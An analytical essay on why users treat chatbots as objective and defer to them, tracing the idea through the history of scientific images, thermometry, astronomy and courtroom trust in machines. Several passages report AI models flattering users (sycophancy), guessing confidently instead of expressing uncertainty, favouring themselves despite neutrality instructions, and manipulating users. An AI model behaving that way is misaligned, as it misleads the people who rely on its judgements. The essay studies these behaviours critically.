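# The perceived mechanical objectivity of language models and its effect on user deference

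## What mechanical objectivity, deference and calibration mean

Mechanical objectivity is the ideal of producing knowledge by a procedure or device that leaves no room for the maker's judgement or wishes. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces it to nineteenth-century scientists who came to trust cameras and self-recording instruments over their own eyes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are also machines, and some users think they are objective in the same way. Perceived objectivity is a user's belief that a source is impartial and free of interests, whether or not it is. This belief might lead people to accept a chatbot's answer in place of their own judgement, though researchers disagree about how often it does.

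In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter describes bringing ChatGPT into a spat with David, her boyfriend of less than six months. A friend who used the chatbot to weed out dating prospects had found it "pretty objective", and the reporter wondered whether a seemingly neutral program could help where people bring their own baggage. She recorded a conversation with David and asked ChatGPT about the transcript. It replied that she was carrying the emotional labour of the relationship, which David said felt like a cliché. She asked for more balance and got much the same answer. Then she told the chatbot not to cast blame, gave it a message in which David complained that she accused him before he had a chance to listen, and asked what was missing on her own end. This time ChatGPT described her part in the trouble, and she thought it was accurate because David had lately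 been picking up a lot of the slack.

Other couples also ask ChatGPT to be a neutral party in their arguments. In Deccan Chronicle's *Couples Call ChatGPT to Clear the Air*, Rhea Mathew, a marketing professional in Mumbai, says that she and her partner paste in their chats and ask for "a neutral take" when an argument starts repeating itself. Volpe's *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist* describes Nick Sadler, a film producer who argued with his wife about whether a free Saturday was open for plans. He set up a group chat for the two of them and ChatGPT, which he told to act as a neutral mediator. It answered that each had behaved logically from their own point of view and that they had a "classification problem". A Reddit user quoted by Government Technology objected when his girlfriend consulted the chatbot about their arguments, because she wrote the prompts and it would agree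 with her before he could explain himself.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Someone who calls a chatbot objective may mean that it has no personal interest in the outcome, that it follows a fixed procedure, or that its answers are accurate, and people rarely say which. Daston and Galison noted that the word now covers "everything from empirical reliability to procedural correctness to emotional detachment". Daston (1992) observed in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* that speakers easily slide from the "objective truth" of a claim to the "objective procedures" behind it and the "objective manner" of the person making it. It is far from obvious why holding back emotion should bring someone closer to the facts.

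Accuracy, disinterest and rule-following are separate properties. A landlord who wants to keep a deposit may still measure the scratch on the floor correctly, so accuracy does not require disinterest. A stranger who overhears a quarrel on a train has no stake in it, but follows no rule in judging it and may get it wrong. A thermometer has no stake and follows a fixed procedure, converting the expansion of a fluid into a number, but that does not guarantee accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains that if mercury, air and water thermometers have evenly spaced scales and agree at 0°C and 100°C, they give different readings in between, so they cannot all be right.

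*The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas, distinguishes eight senses of "objectivity", none of which reduces to another. Her example of a fixed procedure is a multiple-choice test, where anyone who marks it with the key gets the same score. This removes the marker's judgement but not values, because somebody chose what would count and where to set the threshold, and those choices go unnoticed once they are part of the procedure. A mistake in the key would also affect every score. Personal detachment doesn't guarantee a right result either, since a detached observer can still misrecord a number or trust an instrument too much.

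People can also mistake balance for objectivity. ChatGPT's reply to the Sadlers sounded objective because it was even-handed. Douglas thinks a middle position is useful when a dispute is legitimate, but a bad idea when one end of the range is, say, racist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a view doesn't gain evidence merely by lying in the middle. If one spouse really had ignored the other's schedule, a reply that took a middle position would have been wrong despite its balance.

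Mechanical objectivity, on Douglas's reading, combines several of these senses. The scientists whom Daston and Galison studied wanted personal restraint and rules that shut out interpretation, and they believed that interpretation got in the way of reliable results. Someone who has absorbed these ideas can move from "this thing has no wishes" to "this thing is right" without noticing the inference. That inference matters because people use the word "objective" to ask for trust. Douglas points out that it conveys "I endorse this and you should too".

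### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that might come next. In the standard training described by *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its prediction error. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so the error is large when the model gave the actual next token a very low probability. After training, developers freeze the weights.

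The software produces an answer by picking one token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% as the first word of a reply. Software that always picks the most likely token will always begin with "yes", while software that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities will begin with "no" 40% of the time, even with the same question and weights. The developer also chooses standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and these change the probabilities.

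A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample instructions with good responses and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. The second stage shifts the weights towards the kind of answers people prefer. Lin stresses that this further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than putting a removable filter over a neutral core.

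Human preference is an imperfect stand-in for quality. In a common method, developers fit a scoring formula to raters' choices, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose the answer that takes their side 55 times in 100, with the two answers otherwise equally good, the agreeable answer scores higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training pushes towards higher scores across a huge number of examples, so even this slight preference can grow into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when the facts or merits do not warrant it. How strong the sycophancy gets also depends on the raters and on what else the developer rewards, so it can't be calculated for a given model from this preference alone.

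The radio reporter asked Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, about her results. Cheng had worked on a study that compared human advice with models' judgements of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were consistently more sycophantic than the humans. Cheng also pointed to the training text, which contains cultural stereotypes, such as the idea that women do most of the emotional labour. Either sycophancy or stereotypes would account for the verdict against David, though neither gives ChatGPT a stake in the relationship. Users who reason from "it doesn't know either of us" to "it will be fair" overlook the possibility that a source can favour one side without having an interest in who wins.

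Telling a model to be neutral, as Sadler did, may not achieve much. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models' bias in favour of themselves, which looks rather like self-interest, fell very little when they were instructed to be "neutral and unbiased". Self-preference differs from siding with the user, so the result does not apply directly to a marital dispute, but it is a reason not to assume that asking a model to be neutral will make it so.

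Training can also favour confident guesses. A model returns probabilities for the next token whether or not its training text contained the answer, and the software always picks one. Scoring makes this worse if a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, because a guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average. Raters who cannot check an answer may also prefer the one that sounds sure. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs as Oracles* that models tend not to express uncertainty and seldom ask clarifying questions. If a question leaves out details, a model tends to fill them in and commit to an answer.

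Calibration is how closely a source's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated source is 70% confident in its answers, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration error is the size of any mismatch. Calibration differs from accuracy. A source that is right 80% of the time but always sounds certain is fairly accurate but poorly calibrated. Unless it hedges the doubtful fifth of its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", its readers have to find the errors themselves.

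### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude towards a source. Psychologists usually define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*). Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), respondents rated how much they trusted six sources of information, including chatbots, experts, and friends and family, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". They rated each source separately on six subjects, from climate change to personal relationships.

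Reliance means acting on a source's answer. People can rely on a source more or less than their trust in it would suggest. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because using it feels risky. They also cite a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention practical reasons to rely on a system, such as saving time. So a survey that finds low trust does not show that people ignore the advice.

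Deference is a narrower concept than reliance: it means adopting a source's answer in place of one's own judgement because of who or what the source is. Sadler deferred if he accepted the remark about a "classification problem" because a neutral machine had produced it, but if he thought it over and found that it fitted, he relied on it without deferring. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite knowing enough to do otherwise. Deference can also show up as self-doubt. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative behaviour by chatbots, a few participants treated the model as an authority that would not mislead them, and some, especially those who knew little about AI, second-guessed themselves. One participant said that a personal question from the bot "crossed a line" but did not call it manipulative.

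Deference can be reasonable. Most people defer to a pharmacist about doses and are better off for it. It becomes a problem when the reason for deferring is false, or when it justifies less trust than the person gives. For example, someone may assume that a source is right because it has no stake in the answer.

### Putting numbers on influence

For questions with a numerical answer, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

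weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, is advised that it holds 300 and settles on 280, the weight of advice is (280 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

A weight of 0.8 can make an estimate more or less accurate. If the jar holds 290 sweets, the person's error fell from 90 to 10, but if it holds 210, the error rose from 10 to 70. The weight alone also can't distinguish deference from persuasion. To separate them, an experimenter has to give two groups the same advice and change only the stated source. If the average weight were 0.8 when people thought the advice came from a model and 0.6 when they thought it came from a person, the difference of 0.2 would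 be the effect of the label.

For questions with right or wrong answers, two rates describe a user's reliance on a model. Overreliance is how often the user accepts the model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is how often the user rejects it when it is right. Two imaginary users can illustrate these rates on a set of 100 questions, of which the model answers 80 correctly.

| | Trusting user | Sceptical user |
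|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Underreliance | 4/80 = 5% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Overreliance | 16/20 = 80% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Most questions the user can get right | 80 | 75 |

The bottom row assumes that each question has one right answer, and that the user replaces every wrong answer they reject with the right one. The trusting user accepts 92 answers and ends with at most 80 correct, the same number as if they had accepted every answer, so the eight rejections gained nothing. The sceptical user catches far more of the model's errors but ends up five points lower, because they reject 20 correct answers while catching 15 wrong ones. Which user is better off depends on the stakes. Where one wrong answer can do serious harm, catching more errors may be worth the five-point loss.

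Both rates can be calculated only when the correct answer is known, and a quarrel about a free Saturday has no such answer. Cheng and colleagues note that sensible use is hard to distinguish from overreliance on personal questions in general, because there is no observable right outcome. Much of what people ask chatbots to judge neutrally is of this kind, but most of the careful measurement concerns questions with checkable answers.

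Each kind of evidence can answer only some of the questions. Historical records can show how people came to trust instruments, but not whether chatbot users today reason the same way. Legal cases document what people did with a machine's output when something was at stake, but they come to light largely because something went wrong, so they can't show how often this happens. Conceptual argument can settle whether a belief in a model's objectivity would be justified, but not whether anyone holds it. Surveys record what people say they think and do, which may be inaccurate. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people and found that participants under-reported how much they sought judgements and decisions from AI. Chat records avoid that problem, but often do not show whether the user followed the advice. Voluntary comments are also incomplete. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial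 Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a count of participants' remarks that an AI was objective or unbiased, with the caution that it misses anyone who thought so but did not write it down. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a label or a tone of voice, but usually in a short task where participants have little at stake. Trials of remedies can show whether a warning or an extra step changes what people accept, provided that the researchers report both how often users accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, since a remedy that made users reject everything would eliminate overreliance.

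## How scientific instruments came to be trusted as objective

Eighteenth-century anatomists believed that an atlas, a large illustrated book that taught readers what a normal skeleton or muscle looks like, was only as good as the judgement of the expert behind it. By the end of the nineteenth century, many scientists were apologising for any trace of themselves in their pictures. Daston and Galison described this reversal in their 1992 essay and again in *Objectivity* (2007), a history of scientific atlases.

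Daston and Galison distinguish three ideals for scientific images. Under truth to nature, an expert portrays the perfect or typical specimen. Under mechanical objectivity, defined in the previous section, an atlas shows a particular specimen, flaws included. Under trained judgement, an expert interprets the record with skill gained through long practice.

### Atlas makers who corrected nature

Bernhard Albinus, a professor of anatomy at Leiden, took great care to make his 1747 atlas accurate. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, then checked the position of its bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. He set up two grids, about four and forty feet from the skeleton, and placed his artist where they lined up. The artist copied what he saw square by square onto a plate with matching lines.

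But the finished engravings show an improved version of that skeleton. Albinus had picked a male skeleton of middling height and good proportions, found it less perfect than he wished, and corrected its faults in the drawing, as a portrait painter might correct a blemish on a handsome face. Daston and Galison explain that he saw no conflict between exactness and improvement. He thought the perfect skeleton was as real as any individual one, and that only someone who had studied many skeletons could know what it looked like.

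Scientists were drawing individual specimens, and using devices to do it, well before mechanical objectivity. William Hunter, a British anatomist, preferred to portray individual bodies. He claimed that his 1774 atlas of the pregnant womb showed each object "exactly as it was seen", though he injected spirits into one womb to restore the shape it had when he first opened the abdomen. He conceded that a figure composed from several bodies could be more precise. For an atlas of 1733, William Cheselden had his artists trace bones with a camera obscura, which projects an image of a scene onto a surface. Cheselden chose the pose of every skeleton, including a cat arching its back at a growling dog, and where he wanted a part to stand out, he altered the drawing with a pencil or the copperplate with a needle. Neither man worried that his own expertise might spoil the result.

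### Letting nature draw itself

Scientists had long supervised their artists, but in the middle of the nineteenth century more of them began to distrust their own judgment too. In *Objectivity and Beyond*, a 2020 interview, Daston told Pleshkov and Surman that these scientists feared projecting their favourite hypotheses onto the data. They had also realised that scientific progress could overturn old theories as well as add to them. A record that didn't depend on theory might survive such changes, and the French pathologist Jean Cruveilhier already hoped around 1830 that his drawings would.

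In the 1850s the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke drew what he saw through his microscope, including yellowing and distorted corners that he knew came from the optics. Galison discusses Funke in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015) and quotes an 1877 speech by the German physiologist Rudolf Virchow. Virchow said he had tried for thirty years to get rid of his subjective side and still found it in places where he had thought himself wholly objective. This effort to remove the subjective also changed the pictures that readers saw. Golinski's (2008) review of Daston and Galison's *Objectivity* in American Scientist mentions the book's pictures of snowflakes, which eighteenth-century artists drew as perfectly symmetrical, though later photographs showed that individual snowflakes never are.

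The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey wanted to replace words as well as drawings with curves that instruments draw directly from bodily movements. In *La Méthode graphique* (1878) he argued that language is older than science and often unsuited to exact measurement. His portable polygraph recorded the pulse of the heart and arteries, breathing and muscular contraction. In a kymograph, one common type of recorder, changes in pressure move a stylus that marks a rotating drum, so the height of the line shows the pressure and its length shows the time. If a doctor describes a pulse as "strong and rapid", a second doctor has to guess what that means. With a trace, the second doctor can measure the height of each beat and count the beats per minute.

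Marey called the curves drawn by recording instruments the "language of the phenomena themselves". He thought that people of any nationality could read them, and that the same method could show a heartbeat or an economic downturn. He also expected it to restrain scientists, since a false connection between two quantities would give an incoherent curve. But people still had to set up the instrument. If the operator doubles the speed of the drum that carries the paper, the same heartbeat takes up twice the length of paper, and a reader who does not know the speed will get the pulse rate wrong.

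The case for leaving such records alone was roughly that a scientist who draws a specimen may draw what a theory leads them to expect. Trying harder does not reliably prevent this, because people do not easily notice their own expectations. A camera has no expectations, so it cannot add this error to the picture. If the scientist then corrects the picture, even to remove an obvious flaw, the error may come back, so it is safer to publish the flaws. This argument addresses only one source of error, since a lens can still distort the picture by bending straight lines.

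Daston and Galison write that "nonintervention, not verisimilitude" was at the heart of mechanical objectivity. On this view, a picture deserves trust because nobody interfered with it, not because it looks like the object. Their best evidence is what scientists gave up to achieve this. Early photographs were black and white and often blurred, and many paintings looked more like their subjects. In 1927 the researcher Erwin Christeller admitted that drawings had many advantages over photographs, but thought photographs were far superior as proof. He left the ragged edges of his tissue samples in the published pictures to show the limits of the technique. Alexander Bruce, who published an atlas of the spinal cord in 1901, would not even add marks to show readers where the cells were.

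Scientists also praised machines for the virtues of a good worker. Marey described his instruments as patient and exact observers, with more senses than people have. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating machines, valued machinery as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". Daston and Galison point out that a machine deserves no credit for such virtues, because a pressure gauge, unlike an honest person, cannot choose to lie. But scientists who doubted their own self-control saw that as an advantage, since they wanted an observer with no will to interfere. They even valued a machine's ignorance of theory and inability to judge.

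### What cameras and X-rays left to people

Scientific atlases still depended on judgement when they used photographs. An 1885 student atlas of bones used carefully selected photographs, which an artist then traced. For some figures in his 1902 atlas of microscopic anatomy, the German anatomist Johannes Sobotta cut up photographs of two or three different samples, reassembled the pieces as a mosaic and checked the drawing against it. Sobotta chose which pieces to combine, even if, as he said, the method left his draughtsman no room for subjective alterations.

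Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, tried to automate the choice of what is typical. In 1878 he exposed a single photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals in turn, to produce the face of the typical criminal. He praised the mechanical precision of the result and said that no two artists would agree on such a face. The procedure treats every portrait by the same rule, but it produces an average face for any group, so a composite doesn't show that criminals share a look.

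People also altered photographs. Galison notes that photographers could stage a scene beforehand or lighten, darken, crop or air-brush the print afterwards, and that journalists were late to adopt rules against retouching. *Life* magazine adopted one in the mid-1930s, while it was still being planned. Software later made alteration much easier. Images accounted for under 3% of the scientific fraud allegations reported by the US Office of Research Integrity in 1990 and over 44% in 2007. Some of that increase may be due to better detection, since editors began using the same software to look for tampering.

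X-rays raised a harder problem, because nobody could compare the picture with an ordinary view of the living patient. Rudolf Grashey, who published X-ray atlases in Germany from 1905, warned that some parts of the body leave no trace on the plate, while some shapes on the plate match nothing an anatomist would find by dissection. Moving the tube or turning the limb could make outlines appear or vanish. An X-ray also flattens a solid body, so radiologists had to X-ray a skeleton with metal tags on its parts to learn how flattening changed the image. Even an accurate image did not show whether an unusual bone was diseased or healthy. Grashey therefore printed many rare but healthy variations, which he compared to wanted posters, so that doctors would recognise them.

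American surgeons worried that juries in malpractice suits would treat X-rays as infallible. In 1900 the American Surgical Association unanimously advised its members to learn to read the images themselves. Pictures made by machine still had to be interpreted, but now by the person who looked at them rather than the person who made them.

Twentieth-century scientists increasingly accepted that interpreting images requires trained judgement. Frederic and Erna Gibbs hoped that their 1941 atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, would train readers to make diagnoses by eye from "subjective criteria". They still recommended measurements wherever possible, but thought that nobody was competent without a practised eye. The physicist Patrick Blackett wrote in 1952 that researchers who study photographs of particle tracks must first learn to recognise every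 known type of event, since only then will they notice an unknown one. Unlike Albinus, who corrected the picture, these experts left it unaltered and taught people how to interpret it.

### Correcting the observer

Despite the praise for machines, scientists still had to measure errors to judge whether a particular reading was right, and they could do so for people as well as for machines. Nineteenth-century astronomers pressed a button to record when a star crossed a wire in the telescope. In a passage from 1900 that Daston and Galison quote, Walter Maunder of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich explained that quick, impulsive observers tend to press early and careful ones late, each by a fairly constant amount. Once the observatory knew an observer's habit, it could adjust their times to match those of a standard observer, a correction astronomers called the personal equation.

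Suppose one observer presses 0.2 seconds later than the standard observer on average. The sky appears to turn about 15 arcseconds per second, so an uncorrected delay would misplace a star near the celestial equator by about 3 arcseconds. The astronomer therefore subtracts 0.2 seconds from each of that observer's times. The times also scatter around their average. If their standard deviation is 0.1 seconds, the average of 25 independent timings has a standard error of 0.1/√25 = 0.02 seconds, which the astronomer can publish beside the result. More timings reduce the standard error but not the constant delay, so astronomers need both repetition and correction.

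If the standard observer is also 0.1 seconds late, every corrected time will be 0.1 seconds late. The observatory's records will agree with one another, so the error will probably go unnoticed until someone compares them with times measured by a different method.

The personal equation dealt with a different kind of subjectivity from the one that troubled Christeller. It corrected for personal quirks, such as a slow thumb. Daston and Galison say that mechanical objectivity was indifferent to such quirks and was meant to keep out judgement and theory. The astronomers didn't need to remove the observer, because they could measure the observer's error.

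### How thermometers earned trust without a true standard

Measuring an instrument's error normally requires a more accurate standard to compare it with, and early thermometer makers had none. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked thermometer scales by his own standard, without reference to anyone else's (quoted in NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*). *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) explains how scientists developed reliable thermometers without assuming from the start that any thermometer was right.

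Early thermometer makers began by looking for fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. They had to show that boiling water is always equally hot without already having a thermometer. Chang's account of how they could do this starts with touch. People can feel that one thing is much hotter than another, and the liquid in a sealed tube rises in the hotter thing, which matches what they feel. Such a tube, called a thermoscope, has no numbers and shows only "hotter" or "colder". It is more consistent than touch, so people came to trust it over touch in cases like lukewarm water, which feels warm after snow and cool after a hot bath. If the liquid reaches the same mark whenever the tube is in boiling water, that supports treating boiling as a fixed point.

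The boiling point of water was less steady than people had hoped, because water can get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. Experimenters learned to place the thermometer in the steam instead, which had a steadier temperature. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, call this kind of process epistemic iteration. Researchers use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which may then correct the original.

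Fixed points still left the middle of the scale open. Makers marked 0 and 100 and divided the space between them evenly, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly with temperature. As the previous section mentioned, different liquids then disagree. The NYU notes give these readings, in degrees Celsius, for three thermometers in the same conditions:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
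| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water does especially badly because it shrinks slightly between 0°C and 4°C before it starts to expand. But the table cannot show that mercury is right. To test whether mercury expands evenly, an experimenter would have to plot its volume against the true temperature, which is what the thermometer is supposed to measure. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It arises whenever people infer a quantity they cannot observe from one they can, using a law that they could check only if they already knew the unobserved quantity.

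Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to find the best thermometer by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C should give a mixture at 50°C, so the best thermometer would be the one that read closest to 50. Mercury came closest. This test assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. Critics rejected that assumption but could not agree on the correction. According to the NYU study questions on the book, the chemist John Dalton thought De Luc's mixtures were hotter than De Luc had assumed, and the mineralogist René Just Haüy thought they were colder. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued from a theory of heat that air was the true thermometer of nature, but that theory was in doubt.

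In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault began judging thermometers only by their comparability, instead of asking which liquid or gas expands evenly. Thermometers of one type had to agree with each other at every temperature, even if they differed in incidental details. He could test this without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed because two made with different kinds of glass gave different readings in the same bath, and both could not be right. Air thermometers still agreed when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air.

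Comparability can expose a bad type of instrument, but it can't prove that a good one is accurate, since thermometers that share a fault will agree with each other. According to the NYU notes, Regnault never established that air expands evenly, and his tests went only up to about 340°C, while potters and metalworkers needed to measure far higher temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood judged the heat of kilns by how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. By Chang's account, each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Such agreement still gives some reason for trust. Shrinking clay, cooling metal and expanding air are likely to go wrong in different ways, so if several such methods agree, a shared mistake is less likely.

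A modern example is the first image of a black hole, which astronomers released in April 2019 after combining data from radio telescopes around the world. Galison, who belonged to the collaboration, told Pleshkov and Surman that its members spent about a year testing whether the bright ring in the image was real or a product of their methods. They left out one telescope after another to see whether the ring still appeared, and they tested their software on artificial images for which they knew the right answer.

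### Criticisms of the three ideals

The evidence does not fit well with the sequence in "The Image of Objectivity" (1992), which reads as if each ideal replaced the one before it. Hunter drew individual bodies in 1774, Christeller was still defending mechanical reproduction in 1927, and field guides to birds and plants print idealised specimens today. Daston conceded in the 2020 interview that the essay had been too attached to a sequence. *Objectivity* (2007) argues instead that the ideals accumulate and can conflict in hard cases, as honesty and loyalty can. In passages quoted in Switzer's (2009) review, the book compares the ideals to new stars that change the sky without replacing the old ones, and denies that there are "razor-sharp boundaries" between periods. The black hole team used all three ideals. Expert groups made images by judgement, an algorithm chose settings, and the team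 averaged the groups' images. The claim that ideals accumulate is weaker but more believable, and it means that mechanical objectivity did not end when scientists began to trust experts again.

Golinski's reservation is that pictures are only one route to objectivity, and that historians have shown methods for analysing numbers were just as important. Daston and Galison accept that their history is incomplete. The omission matters because the thermometer and the personal equation belong largely to the history of measurement. Someone who read only about atlases might think that scientists trusted instruments mainly for moral reasons.

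*Objectivity and Historiography* (Kusch, 2009) criticises how Daston and Galison explain the rise of mechanical objectivity. They treat political, economic and technological causes as too remote to explain it, and look instead to new ideas of what a good scientist is like. Galison rejects the technological explanation because an instrument doesn't determine how people use it. Cheselden improved on what his camera obscura showed, while scientists a century later used the same device and tried hard not to improve anything. This is a good argument against the view that photography created mechanical objectivity, but it doesn't rule out political or economic causes. Switzer objects that Daston and Galison present their own history as a neutral report on the alternatives, and so bring back for historians the objectivity they had treated as a product of history in the sciences.

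Daston says that giving a concept a history does not debunk it, and rejects some early critics' reading of the project as a claim that objectivity does not exist. Atlas prefaces are evidence of what scientists wanted colleagues to believe about their methods, but not of what the public thought of photographs. Daston and Galison argue that by 1900 the photograph had become a general symbol of neutral truth, but their essay has much less evidence for this than for its claims about scientists.

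### Earned and apparent authority

People can trust an instrument for two separate reasons. Its authority is earned if they have compared its readings with standards and other instruments, corrected the errors they could measure, and found that other people get the same results. Its authority is apparent if they see nobody in the process whose judgment, wishes or interference could have affected the reading.

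Earned authority and apparent authority can exist separately. An astronomer whose personal equation (their consistent error in timing observations) is known has earned authority, although a person is plainly involved at every step. Early X-rays had a great deal of apparent authority before doctors had worked out what the shadows meant. A good thermometer has both kinds today, so its users rarely need to ask which one they are relying on.

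When an instrument earns its authority through testing, a careful user can find out the limits of that authority. Regnault's tests supported the air thermometer up to about 340°C, so using one in a hotter furnace went beyond the evidence. Apparent authority, which comes from an instrument's lack of wishes, doesn't help users find such limits, because a camera has no wishes even when its picture misleads.

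## How courts and offices came to trust machines and numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a study of engineers, actuaries and other administrators, the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often adopt numerical rules because other people distrust their judgement. He thinks the pressure to use numbers came mostly from politics, rather than from their success in the natural sciences. An unelected official is open to accusations of favouritism, and a decision made by a fixed rule "has at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal".

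One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams and levees that members of Congress want for their own districts. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal flood-control projects only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the costs, so the Corps had to put a price on benefits such as protected crops and buildings. The Corps could use the rule to turn down a bad project without seeming to take sides, and to defend projects it wanted against outside attacks. But the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that built irrigation dams, each designed their calculations to favour their own interests.

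The rule left room for judgment in the choice of discount rate. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. Analysts usually treat future money as worth less than present money, so they discount each year's benefit at some rate r. The total benefit in millions is then 5 × (1 − (1 + r)^−50) / r. At a rate of 3% this is about $129 million, and the dam passes. At 5% it is about $91 million, and the dam fails. Two analysts who use the same rate will get the same answer, but an agency that wants the dam has a reason to argue for 3%.

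Porter compares the US Army Corps of Engineers with the French state engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées, an elite body whose secure position meant it had less need to rely on fixed rules. Victorian actuaries fought government attempts to standardise accounts because they wanted to protect their expert discretion. Porter argues that even high-energy physicists depend heavily on knowing and trusting one another.

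A handful of case studies can't establish how often weak authority explains a numerical rule, but they do suggest that people may cite a machine to protect themselves from blame, whether or not they believe it. A manager who rejects a job applicant because of a computer score may privately doubt the score but find it easier to defend than a hunch. To an observer, this looks the same as deferring to the machine.

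### Photographs and lie detectors

When lawyers began to bring photographs to trial in the nineteenth century, they could not cross-examine the camera as they would a witness. Jennifer Mnookin's *The Image of Truth* (1998) describes how American judges responded by comparing photographs to maps and diagrams. A witness who knew the place swore that the picture was a fair likeness, and in theory the picture only illustrated the testimony. Daston and Galison explain that scientists had valued photographs because the camera seemed to remove human influence from the picture, but the courtroom rule made a photograph depend on a witness. Mnookin argues that the comparison with diagrams understated how persuasive photographs were.

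The rule also didn't work when a bank camera filmed a robbery that no witness had seen. In the twentieth century, American courts came to accept such pictures as evidence in their own right, under the "silent witness" theory. The party offering the picture shows that the process behind it was reliable, rather than finding someone who saw the event. This can include testimony about how the camera worked and who handled the film.

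Courts were less willing to accept the lie detector. Like the recording instruments that Marey admired, it draws curves of bodily changes, such as breathing, pulse and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. The curves may be accurate, but the examiner has to infer lying from them, and an honest person who is frightened can produce curves similar to a liar's. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit an early test based on blood pressure, because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field.

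In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court upheld a complete ban on polygraph evidence in military trials. Justice Clarence Thomas noted that scientists still disagreed about the polygraph's reliability. In a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined, he also worried that the polygraph's "aura of infallibility" could lead jurors to abandon their duty to assess credibility. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, thought this argument went too far. Neither side had to show how jurors really behave, so the case is better evidence of judges' fears than of jurors' beliefs. Some American courts do admit polygraph results, for instance when both sides agree beforehand.

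### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law used to require proof that a computer was working. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

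In 1997 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed repealing section 69 without a replacement. The Post Office had written to the Commission in 1995 to support the change, as Computer Weekly revealed in 2021. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly, or in the Ministry's summary that "the computer is always right", unless someone produces evidence to the contrary.

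The legal presumption that a machine was working properly is older than computers. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic version, under which courts "will presume that mechanical instruments were in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary. That is sensible for a speedometer or traffic lights, where most serious faults are easy to notice. But software can work for almost everyone and still fail after an unusual series of events. In November 2020, nine experts warned the government that the presumption was unsafe. The Law Gazette quotes their objection that it "suggests a binary question of whether the computer is working or not".

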